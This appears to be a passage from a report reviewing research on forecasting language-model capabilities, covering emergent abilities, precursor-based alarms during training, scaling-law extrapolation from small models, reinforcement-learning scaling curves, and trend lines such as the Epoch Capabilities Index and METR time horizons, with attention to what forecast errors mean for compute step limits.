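*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) separated the loss by individual example and found many abrupt drops that the averaged curve hides, much as Gwern had supposed in 2021.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen et al., 2026) traced such changes inside Pythia, a family of open models, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task the model had to supply only the next token of a repeated sequence, so errors could not compound over a long answer. Some of the small models never learned the task, but all ten did at each of the two largest sizes. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

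In the run the researchers plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, which are at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The change coincided with new patterns of attention, the mechanism through which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. When the researchers copied those patterns into the earlier checkpoint, they recovered most of the ability. The choice of metric can't explain a jump like this, because the probability of a single token is a continuous measure.

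### Howe's forecasts within a training run

If a change inside the network comes before an ability appears, a developer could use it as a warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this on induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after "A B" and a later "A", the model predicts "B". Researchers already knew of a precursor, an attention component that picks out the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, differing only in their random seeds, and recorded when the precursor and the ability appeared in each.

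The 30 runs gained the ability after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, in almost the same order as they had developed the precursor (rank correlation 0.977, where 1 means identical order). The precursor appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of training. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but it gave only 50 steps' notice even with its threshold chosen in hindsight, so it mostly detected the ability as it appeared.

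Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and the ability appeared inside that window in all of the other 15. With the forecasting rule fixed beforehand, the forecasts were also correct in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs with a different artificial language.

To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could not acquire the ability. Ten were trained without repeated sequences and five had only one layer, and none set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful even without induction, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was blocked. Requiring early signs of copying behaviour as well as the precursor eliminated these false alarms. In ten runs where induction could develop, the combined signal predicted the order perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

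The fixed lead of 975 steps failed when Howe changed how fast the models trained. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, made the gap between precursor and ability 2.27 times as long. A ratio worked better than a fixed lead. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the steps it took for the ability to appear. If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the revised rule forecasts the ability at about step 5,950, with a window from 5,550 to 6,800. The rule succeeded in all five runs at a new learning rate, but Howe has no tested explanation for the ratio.

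Howe restricts the claim to named abilities with known precursors in small models. The forecasts cover one ability in artificial languages, and most of the abilities that worry developers have no known precursor. A frontier company also has only one large run, with neither 30 copies to calibrate the forecast nor blocked models to measure false alarms. In separate experiments on small networks, the forecaster that best avoided false alarms no longer gave advance warning when Howe changed the training method.

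Within those limits, this kind of alarm would give more notice than ordinary tests during a run. If an ability were going to appear on day 60 of a run, the alarm would go off at about day 51, based on Howe's ratio. That leaves nine days, which is enough time to pause training but not to build safeguards that take six months.

### What each kind of suddenness means for a step limit

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in ability but not all. How a reported jump affects a step limit depends on its cause.

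When a whole task succeeds suddenly because many small parts have become reliable, a developer can still forecast it if it knows the parts and how their errors combine. However, it can't forecast the task as far ahead as the parts. In the 50-token example, if the developer forecasts 99% accuracy per token and the true figure is 98%, it will predict about 60% success on the whole answer instead of 36%. The developer should therefore base its limit on the forecast error for the whole task. It needs experiments that use small models to forecast large ones to find out how far ahead it can predict even the parts.

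If models score at chance on an ability until the loss reaches an unknown threshold, the developer can't extrapolate from early scores to predict when the ability will appear. Scaling in small steps still limits how far a model can pass the threshold before the developer tests it. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, scores rose gradually after the threshold, so a developer that took small steps and tested for the right ability would probably find a weak version first.

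Variation between seeds is harder to control with a limit on compute. Suppose 30% of runs at a given size would acquire a dangerous ability, and the developer's last model happened not to. Another model of the same size, trained with the same methods, would have a step size of 1x, which any step limit allows, but it would still have a 30% chance of acquiring the ability. The developer would therefore need to test every new model, including those no larger than the last, and forecast the probability that a model acquires the ability instead of a single score.

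Because a model can learn an ability abruptly within a run, the timing of tests matters. In the earlier example of a 100-day run that pauses at each doubling, an ability that appeared on day 51 would go unnoticed until day 100. The developer could shorten that delay by testing more often late in the run or, for the few abilities with a known precursor, by watching for the precursor throughout.

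## Experiments on predicting large models from small ones

Researchers measure forecast range by predicting a large model's performance from smaller ones and comparing the prediction with the result. They have predicted loss and scores on a few well-known tests over steps of 1,000x or more. For abilities that the small models lack, and for gains from reinforcement learning, most of the successful forecasts cover steps of only 2x to 5x.

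### From small runs to a forecast

The standard method has five steps.

1. Train a series of small models, called a ladder, with the same recipe but increasing amounts of compute.
2. Fit a curve that relates compute to loss.
3. Fit a second curve that relates loss to the score on a task.
4. Extend the first curve to the compute of the planned model, and use the second to convert the predicted loss into a predicted score.
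5. Train the large model and compare its score with the forecast.

Some researchers fit task scores directly to compute, without using loss. Others replace general loss with the model's loss on correct answers to the task. Since all models in a ladder use the same recipe, the step size in effective compute is just the target model's compute divided by that of the largest small model.

The fifth step is expensive, so researchers often use large models that already exist and leave those models' results out when fitting the curves. This tests the arithmetic of the forecast, but the researchers already know which tasks the larger models learned to do.

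Even the first curve can be unreliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that the use of small models led two major studies to differ on how loss depends on model size and data. A later survey found that scaling-law estimates were hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known forecasts of this kind appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code without using any results from the run. It based the prediction on small models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was highly accurate, although OpenAI published it as a graph without an error figure.

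A loss forecast alone leaves much uncertainty about scores. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% and GPT-4 scored 67.0%. Loss fell by about 0.08 between the two models, according to figures OpenAI published in 2026, so each 0.01 of loss corresponded to roughly 2.4 points. A forecaster who missed the loss by 0.01 could therefore expect to miss the score by about 2.4 points, on top of any error in the curve relating loss to score.

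OpenAI also predicted HumanEval performance directly from compute, using models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's. It fitted the relationship

−mean(log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. As an invented example, let k be 0.25 and let the typical (geometric mean) pass rate be 10% at one thousandth of the target's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute divides the left-hand side by 1.78, so the typical pass rate rises to 27%, then 48%, then 66%.

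Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the formula only works for problems that the small models sometimes solve. OpenAI therefore restricted it to problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

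The 1,000x range therefore applies to an ability the small models already had to some degree. The 15 excluded problems are closer to what a safety team needs to forecast, because small models rarely or never solved them.

OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. One example is Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge a past bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline.

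### Using fine-tuning to predict emergence

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast abilities on which every existing model scores at chance. They fine-tuned weak models, training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models rose above chance at a higher loss than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, weaker models could learn the task.

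They described the rise with a bent line:

score = B + A·max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's pretraining loss and B is the score of a model without the ability. E is the point of emergence, the loss below which scores start to rise, and A is how steeply they rise. The point of emergence depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

The researchers fitted the constants k, α and C to the results of many fine-tuning runs. They then extended this curve down to the number of examples in a normal prompt to predict when a model would acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

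Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ability emerges at a loss of 2.10 after fine-tuning on 4,000 examples, at 2.05 with 1,000 and at 2.00 with 250. If α is 1, each fourfold cut in examples lowers the loss at which the ability emerges by 0.05. With only five examples in a prompt, the ability should then emerge at a loss of about 1.86. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.98 could make this forecast before any of its models showed the ability from a prompt alone.

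Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the law to checkpoints of the model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against the versions with 7 and 13 billion on four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). They counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss at emergence. When they used all the checkpoints of the smallest model, all four predictions succeeded.

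They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early they could have made each forecast. The largest successful steps were 4.3x on MMLU, 3.9x on GSM8K, 2.3x on CoLA and 1.9x on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one forecast between two successful ones failed, probably because of noise. A developer who assumed a 4x range would therefore have been wrong on half of the benchmarks.

The permitted error is also fairly large. In a separate case study, Snell and colleagues estimated that a hypothetical version of Meta's Llama 2 with about 325 billion parameters would have a loss 0.15 lower than the version with 70 billion. On that curve, an error of 0.1 corresponds to a factor of almost three in model size. The conversion differs for other model families, but a successful prediction could still misjudge the required compute by a large part of the step in compute.

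That case study used APPS, a coding benchmark on which all three Llama 2 models solved less than 0.2% of problems. The researchers predicted that the ability would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger model trained on the same data, so they couldn't check the forecast. The result still shows that fine-tuning can shift emergence on a harder task.

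The method predicts when scores will begin to rise but not how high they will go. It also needs training examples of the ability. For a dangerous ability, the developer would have to collect those examples and teach the task to its weaker models. If that worked, someone with access to those models' parameters might be able to do the same, so the experiment could reveal a present danger as well as a future one.

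### How often loss predicts scores

The second curve in the standard method depends on a stable relationship between loss and scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often this holds. For 18 of them (39%), scores closely fit a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of loss.

On some of the other 28 tasks, models got worse with scale, or improved and then declined. On others, scores jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no visible trend. Schaeffer and colleagues identified changes in the probabilities of wrong options as a cause of unpredictable multiple-choice scores, and such changes may explain some of these results.

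Small changes in the set-up also altered the trends. The researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of conversational question answering. The models trained on RedPajama appeared to improve sooner when loss was measured on held-out text from C4, but the order reversed when it was measured on computer code, even though the models and their test scores were the same.

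They also found ten tasks that two research groups had both studied. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. The trend was easier to see in the other group's results, which covered a wider range of models.

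Lourie and colleagues did not extrapolate to larger models, so their study has no step size, and 39% is not a success rate for forecasts. The actual rate could be higher, because noisy scores can still have a predictable average, or lower, because a curve that fits well can fail at larger scales. Still, the result means a developer needs to establish a reliable relationship for each dangerous-capability test, rather than assume one exists because it found one on another benchmark. Lourie and colleagues allow that better methods may make these relationships more dependable.

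### Giving small models hints

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that makes a test easier in small steps until weak models can do some of it. In one version, the model sees the first part of a worked solution. In another, it sees the whole solution with some words hidden. A third version combines the model's predictions for each token with those of a stronger "teacher" model.

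Scores rise smoothly as the amount of help increases, and extra help has much the same effect as extra scale. The researchers fitted a single equation to both:

score = max(F, B + (A − B)·σ(β₁·log C + β₂·H + β₃))

C is training compute and H is the amount of help. F is the floor that scores stay at before the ability appears, and A and B are the upper and lower limits of the S-curve. The other constants determine how much help has the same effect as a given increase in compute. For example, with a base-10 logarithm, if β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 4, increasing H by 0.5 has the same effect as multiplying compute by ten. To forecast scores on the ordinary test, the researchers set H to zero.

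They tested this on Delphi, a ladder of models from 447 million to 25 billion parameters. The largest used 10^23 operations and scored 25.9% on GSM8K. The version with a teacher predicted this score to within 3 points from models that used at most 10^20 operations, 1,000x fewer than the largest. A standard curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Even when fitted to models only 10x smaller than the target, the standard curve was 12 points too low.

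The researchers repeated the forecast with nine sets of small models, the weakest set stopping 5,600x short of the target. The average error was 3.3 points and the largest was 6.6. These results depended on having several training runs at most sizes. With one random seed at each size, the average error rose to 10.2 points.

Across Delphi and four families of post-trained models, forecasts with hints had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for standard curves. The tests for the post-trained models included AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. In one case, the standard curve predicted a score close to 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

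This is the best evidence so far that a developer can forecast an ability over a long range when its small models score near zero, but it is weaker evidence that a frontier developer could do so. The 1,000x forecast used another company's model as the teacher and showed that model the full solution. When the researchers instead used the largest model in the fitting set as the teacher for other families, the forecasts were poor. The two versions without a teacher need only worked solutions. On Delphi, one substantially overestimated scores and the other underestimated them beyond 10x, though averaging the two forecasts mostly cancelled these errors.

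The main results also exclude pairs of benchmark and model family where every model scored zero. This makes sense for a study of how scores rise, but a developer doesn't know in advance whether its next model will score zero. The median error is therefore little help in estimating how often the method would raise a false alarm.

### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Other recent methods predict the rest of a training run from its beginning. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network on data from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network uses the first 20% of a new run to predict scores for the rest. Its inputs are the scores so far and the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to individual tokens of held-out text.

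The forecasts had a mean absolute error of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for standard S-curves, even though the researchers gave the S-curves the model's true future loss. The forecasts also remained accurate on models with up to 12 billion parameters and on one with a different architecture. A range that should have contained 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

The largest extrapolation here is 5x, from 20% of one run to its end, rather than from a small model to a large one. An error of two points is also less impressive on tasks where scores barely change. On MMLU, the network's error was 2.0 points, but always guessing the average score from the training data would have given an error of only 3.9. On BoolQ, the figures were 5.3 and 7.0. The network did much better on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, with an error of 0.5 points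 compared with 6.6 for the average.

The method would be most useful to a developer deciding whether to continue a run. In the earlier example of a 100-day run with eight times the compute of the last model, the developer could test the model on day 20, when it had used 1.6 times the last model's compute. A forecast for day 100 would then give 80 days' notice, compared with nine days from Howe's precursor method, but the developer would need a test on which early scores were informative. Hu and colleagues studied only classification tasks, in which a model chooses among fixed answers.

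Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for signs of progress in models that can't yet solve a task. Such a model may still be able to predict the next step of an expert's solution, so they gave a model the written solution and recorded how well it predicted each token. From these predictions they calculated 80 measures, such as how often the expert's token was among the model's top five choices.

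On six hard reasoning benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and professional knowledge, a combination of these measures ranked 18 models in nearly the right order. Its rank correlation with their true scores was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for general loss. But ranking existing models doesn't involve extrapolating in compute. The researchers did extrapolate on these benchmarks over a step of about 4x within one pretraining run, but they predicted the proxy measures, not the scores. Their average error was 3% of the range that each measure covered during training. During post-training, they extrapolated the measures over a step of nearly 2x, with an average error of 3.8%.

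Patel and colleagues forecast actual scores only on ten easier multiple-choice benchmarks. They used the first 80,000 steps of a 1.4-million-step run to forecast results at the end, about 18x further into training. The proxy method had an average error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from general loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. It was the most accurate method on five of the ten benchmarks, and its largest error on any benchmark was 6.9 points. The forecasts all concern one model with 7 billion parameters, and Patel and colleagues leave open whether the same curves hold between models of different sizes.

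The study also found that very small models could rank 25 collections of training text using about one hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. Choosing the better of two collections is easier than predicting a score, so this result does not show that scores can be forecast across a 100,000-fold increase in compute.

### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Forecasts of pretraining miss abilities that a model gains later. To predict these, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-curve to the results of reinforcement learning:

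R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how quickly it improves.

In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one chip. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the rest of the run, a 2x extrapolation. For a larger model, the extrapolation was from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, or 2.8x. Across three repeated runs, the estimated performance ceiling varied by about 2 points in either direction. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which made forecasting relatively easy.

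The training method had to be stable and stay fixed. Some methods that did better with little compute did worse with more, and changing the numerical precision of one calculation raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) tested extrapolation outside the training domain. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point each run had used nearly twice as much compute. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but less so for individual coding and planning benchmarks.

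The S-curve and a straight line, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on both subjects levelled off.

A hypothetical example illustrates why a step of 2x is too small to show which curve is right. Suppose the starting score is 20%, the ceiling is 60%, B is 1 and the model has just reached the midpoint, 40%. A straight line with the same slope differs from the S-curve by 0.3 points after one doubling, about 2 points at 4x and about 10 points at 16x. A developer could therefore find that either curve fits at 2x and still make a serious error in predicting the result of its next large increase.

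Actual increases have been much larger than the steps in these experiments. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for its predecessor o1. A limit on total compute could allow such an increase. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used reinforcement-learning compute equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute, so multiplying that by ten would have increased the total by only about a third. A developer would need a separate forecast, and probably a separate limit, for reinforcement learning.

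### Forecast ranges compared

The steps in this table are ratios of compute. For reinforcement learning they refer only to that stage. Errors in points are percentage points.

| Study | Largest step predicted | Target | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10,000x | GPT-4's loss on internal code | No figure; close match |
| OpenAI | 1,000x | HumanEval pass rates, without the 15 hardest problems | No figure; close match except on the easiest group |
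| Snell and colleagues | 1.9x to 4.3x, depending on the benchmark | Loss at which an ability emerges | Less than 0.1 in loss |
| Van Adrichem and colleagues | 5,600x, with a teacher model | GSM8K score | At most 6.6 points; under 3 points at 1,000x |
| Hu and colleagues | 5x within a run | 66 classification tasks | 1.99 points on average |
| Patel and colleagues | 18x within a run | Ten multiple-choice benchmarks | 2.4 points on average |
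| Patel and colleagues | About 4x within a run | Proxy measures for six reasoning benchmarks | 3% of each measure's range |
| Khatri and colleagues | 2x and 2.8x | Mathematics problems like those in training | Close match; ceiling varied by ±2 points between runs |
| Cheng and colleagues | Nearly 2x | Mathematics, coding and planning | No single figure; larger outside mathematics |

The longest ranges are for loss, for problems that small models could already solve and for a maths benchmark with worked solutions. Longer forecasts may be possible where the ranges are shorter, since some researchers tried only one step. Snell and colleagues did look for the limit, and their forecasts failed beyond it. Their best result is close to the 4x increase that triggers new tests under some company policies.

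### Dangerous and untested abilities

Errors on dangerous abilities are likely to be larger than those in the table, partly because researchers can only check a forecast on a task that some larger model can already do. They usually know how that model scored before they begin, and they can publish the method that worked best on the tasks they tried. A developer preparing for a new danger has to choose its method before it knows how the larger model will score.

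The best methods also need worked solutions (for hints and proxy measures) or training examples (for fine-tuning). Exam questions come with these, but a months-long laboratory project or an intrusion into an unfamiliar network may not. Long tasks are also expensive to test. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. At those prices, ten attempts at each of eleven hint levels, as in their experiments on competition problems, would cost $330,000 to $550,000 per model. Smaller models are cheaper to run, but the developer would need to test a series of them at different sizes.

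Most of the experiments keep the training recipe constant, but companies change theirs between generations. When Hu and colleagues applied standard curves to models with different data, sizes and architectures, the errors were about four times as large as those for new runs of familiar models. Their neural network did better, but they didn't test it on a frontier company's models.

Reinforcement learning adds another source of error, because training on one subject can change performance on others. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma, a Google model, on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but their scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics and coding. A developer could correctly forecast the skill it was training and still be wrong about whether a dangerous skill would improve or decline.

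Average errors can also hide the mistakes that matter most for safety. Overestimating a dangerous ability wastes time, while underestimating it may leave the developer without safeguards, yet the usual averages weight both errors equally. An error of 3 percentage points also matters more when the success rate is near zero than when it is near 50%. Suppose a developer predicts that a model will never succeed at a harmful task, but it succeeds 3% of the time. A user who can make 50 independent attempts and recognise a success has a 78% chance of getting at least one.

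None of these error figures apply to abilities that nobody has thought to test. For the dangers they do test for, developers could start to measure the error directly by registering forecasts before training a large model, then publishing the failures as well as the successes. This would give them a record of forecast errors on the abilities that a step limit is meant to control. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register such forecasts for a range of capabilities and hoped this would become common practice.

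## Forecasts from public benchmark records and from experts

Most people outside the large AI companies can't train a series of increasingly large models to make a forecast. Instead, they can extrapolate published test scores for hundreds of models against compute or release date, or ask experts.

### Pooling the scores of many models

A company that trains several sizes of model with one recipe usually releases only three to five of them, too few to fit a reliable curve. Models from different companies can't simply be fitted to one curve, because some companies get much more ability from the same compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a way to combine data from different companies' models.

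They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first was roughly general ability, the second reasoning and the third programming. Ruan and colleagues then fitted two relationships:

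score = σ(α + β·S)

S = θ·log C + ν

S is the model's position on the three combinations, C is its training compute and σ is the S-curve from earlier sections. The constants α and β depend on the task and are the same for every model. Only θ and ν differ between families, and they describe how efficiently each family turns compute into ability.

For example, one of their fitted curves is for unscrambling words, a task on Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. It gives a score of about 9% for a model equivalent to the smallest Llama 2, which was trained with 8.4 × 10^22 operations, 44% with ten times that compute, and 85% with a hundred times. A researcher who had tested only a few models along that curve could easily have seen a jump.

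To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted most of their curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the scores of the 30 trained with more. Of those 30, the largest with a published compute figure used 75 times as much as the smallest Llama 2. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them against 20 newer models in September. The forecasts were accurate on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and much better than forecasts from compute alone.

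For one further task, converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, Ruan and colleagues correctly predicted that the ability would emerge, but their forecast didn't match the path of the scores. They suggest that their eight benchmarks didn't cover the skills involved. Wei had found a sharp bend in the loss on the same task. In another test, Ruan and colleagues used the scores of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would act as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. The predictions were accurate when they held out the top 10% of models, but somewhat too low when they held out the top 20%.

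The method is better at predicting a model's result on an expensive or dangerous test from its standard benchmark scores than at predicting a model's capabilities before training. Ruan and colleagues predicted a strong model's score on a new task from that model's own scores on the standard benchmarks, which nobody has until the model exists. A developer planning a training run would first have to forecast those scores from compute, using only its own family of models. When the researchers tried forecasting from compute within single families, their forecasts for each of the two families they tested were accurate on one task and poor on another.

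### Which relationships last

A curve fitted to last year's models may be wrong for this year's, even at the same compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this using about 5,000 existing evaluations of open models and 2,000 new ones. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated a boundary, the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given amount of pretraining compute should fall below. At 10^24 operations, the boundary was 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

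They sorted models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the boundary to each period and tested it on the next. The boundary was stable on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), BBH (a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning). On these, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Two points is a large error here, because only 2% of models should exceed the boundary and a two-point shortfall doubles that share.

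The boundary kept rising on the MATH problems and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, a test of following instructions. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH between the earliest and latest models in the data, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this rise may come from longer training, since the analysis fixes the number of parameters but not the compute.

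The tests between periods stayed within the earlier period's range of compute, so they measure only one part of a forecast, how far new methods shift scores at a fixed compute budget, and not the error from scaling up. That shift was small over a few months on four benchmarks, but on mathematics, which companies train for heavily, a developer relying on the old curve would have underestimated its next model even without using more compute.

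### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a trend line

Companies often don't disclose how much compute went into their best models, so many forecasters plot ability against release date instead. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is useful for this because it puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

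Epoch AI analysed data from 1 September 2026 and fitted two lines to record-setting models. One line covers models that reason at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, and rises by 14 points a year. The other covers earlier record-setters and others without this feature, and rises by 6 points a year. The latest record in the data was 162.5, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

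Epoch AI also calculated a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model, depending on when it appears.

| Release date | Trend | 90% interval | Width, in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 (last model fitted) | 162.0 | 158.9 to 166.9 | 6.8 |
| 1 October 2026 | 166.4 | 163.0 to 172.1 | 7.7 |
| 1 January 2027 | 170.0 | 166.2 to 176.4 | 8.6 |

The last column divides the width of the interval by the rate of progress. Most of the uncertainty exists before any extrapolation, because models scatter around the line and their own scores are uncertain. Claude Fable 5's score, for example, has a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. Extrapolating almost seven months ahead adds less than two months to the width. This holds only if the rate of progress stays constant, as the calculation assumes.

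Ho and colleagues used an earlier version of the scale to estimate that the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. They extended this trend three years, to October 2028, and converted the result into time horizon, a conversion that magnifies small errors. The central forecast was for tasks that take a person 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

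### METR's time horizon as a trend line

METR calculates time horizon from a model's results on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people anywhere from seconds to many hours. For each model it fits the curve

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

where p is the chance of success and t is the time a human expert needs. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. As an invented example, if α is 3.6, β is 0.6 and t is in minutes, the 50% time horizon is 64 minutes. The 80% time horizon is only 13 minutes, so the choice of success rate matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what a model can do reliably.

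When METR (2026) updated its set of tasks in January, it estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 130.8 days since 2023. Time horizons grow about sevenfold each year at the faster rate and 3.6-fold at the slower one. Two-year forecasts that start from the same AI model would therefore differ by a factor of almost four, depending on whether they use the whole record or only the part since 2023.

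Individual measurements are also imprecise. In a March research note, METR (2026) attributed much of the uncertainty to having only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions. At the recent rate, a factor of two is more than four months of progress.

The best models have since exceeded the range that the test can measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this was the last model added to the chart. The chart still records past progress, but a developer can't use it to measure how far its models are from a threshold of, say, 40 hours.

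### How earlier trend lines did

To back-test a trend, forecasters hide the later data, fit a line to the rest and compare its projection with the hidden data. Ho and colleagues did this with a cutoff at the start of September 2024 and slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date to make the test hard, because the first reasoning models came out that month. Every model that later advanced the frontier in their data was a reasoning model.

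The error grows if the forecaster doesn't notice the change. Extending Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but the actual record was 162.5. The gap of 18 or 19 points is about 16 months of progress at the newer rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, predicted results up to 12 months ahead, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They had chosen in advance to treat the six-month forecasts as the main test. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. After an initial jump, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning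 models.

This comparison overstates how well the winning curve could have predicted progress, because someone forecasting in mid-2024 didn't know that reasoning models would start a new trend line and couldn't have estimated its slope until several of them existed. Several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change to April 2024 and estimated that progress rose from about 8 ECI points a year to about 15. The more recent figures of 6 and 14 come from dividing the models by type instead of by date.

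In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method for detecting accelerations in AI progress usually detected a doubling in the rate within two to three months. But it also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of simulations in which the rate had not changed. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but a developer that stopped training at every alarm would often stop when progress had not accelerated.

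### Test preparation, choice of tests and units

Rising scores don't always mean that models have become more able in general. Developers increasingly train on the kinds of question that appear in benchmarks, which can raise a score more than it raises the underlying ability. Contamination, in which the test questions themselves get into the training data, is a separate problem that can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues note that training on similar questions can make performance look more predictable, and that the trend over time can then partly reflect changes in test preparation.

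They also looked for contamination on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by comparing models' scores with their scores on another set of mathematics problems. Models released after the competition did slightly better than expected, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.15). This is weak evidence against a large effect from contamination, and it doesn't show whether there was a small one.

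The trend also depends on which tests are used. The three measures that showed acceleration in Epoch AI's comparison consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. A fourth, WeirdML, gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools, and it showed no acceleration. However, WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the comparison could have missed an acceleration. Still, a dangerous ability may not follow the general trend.

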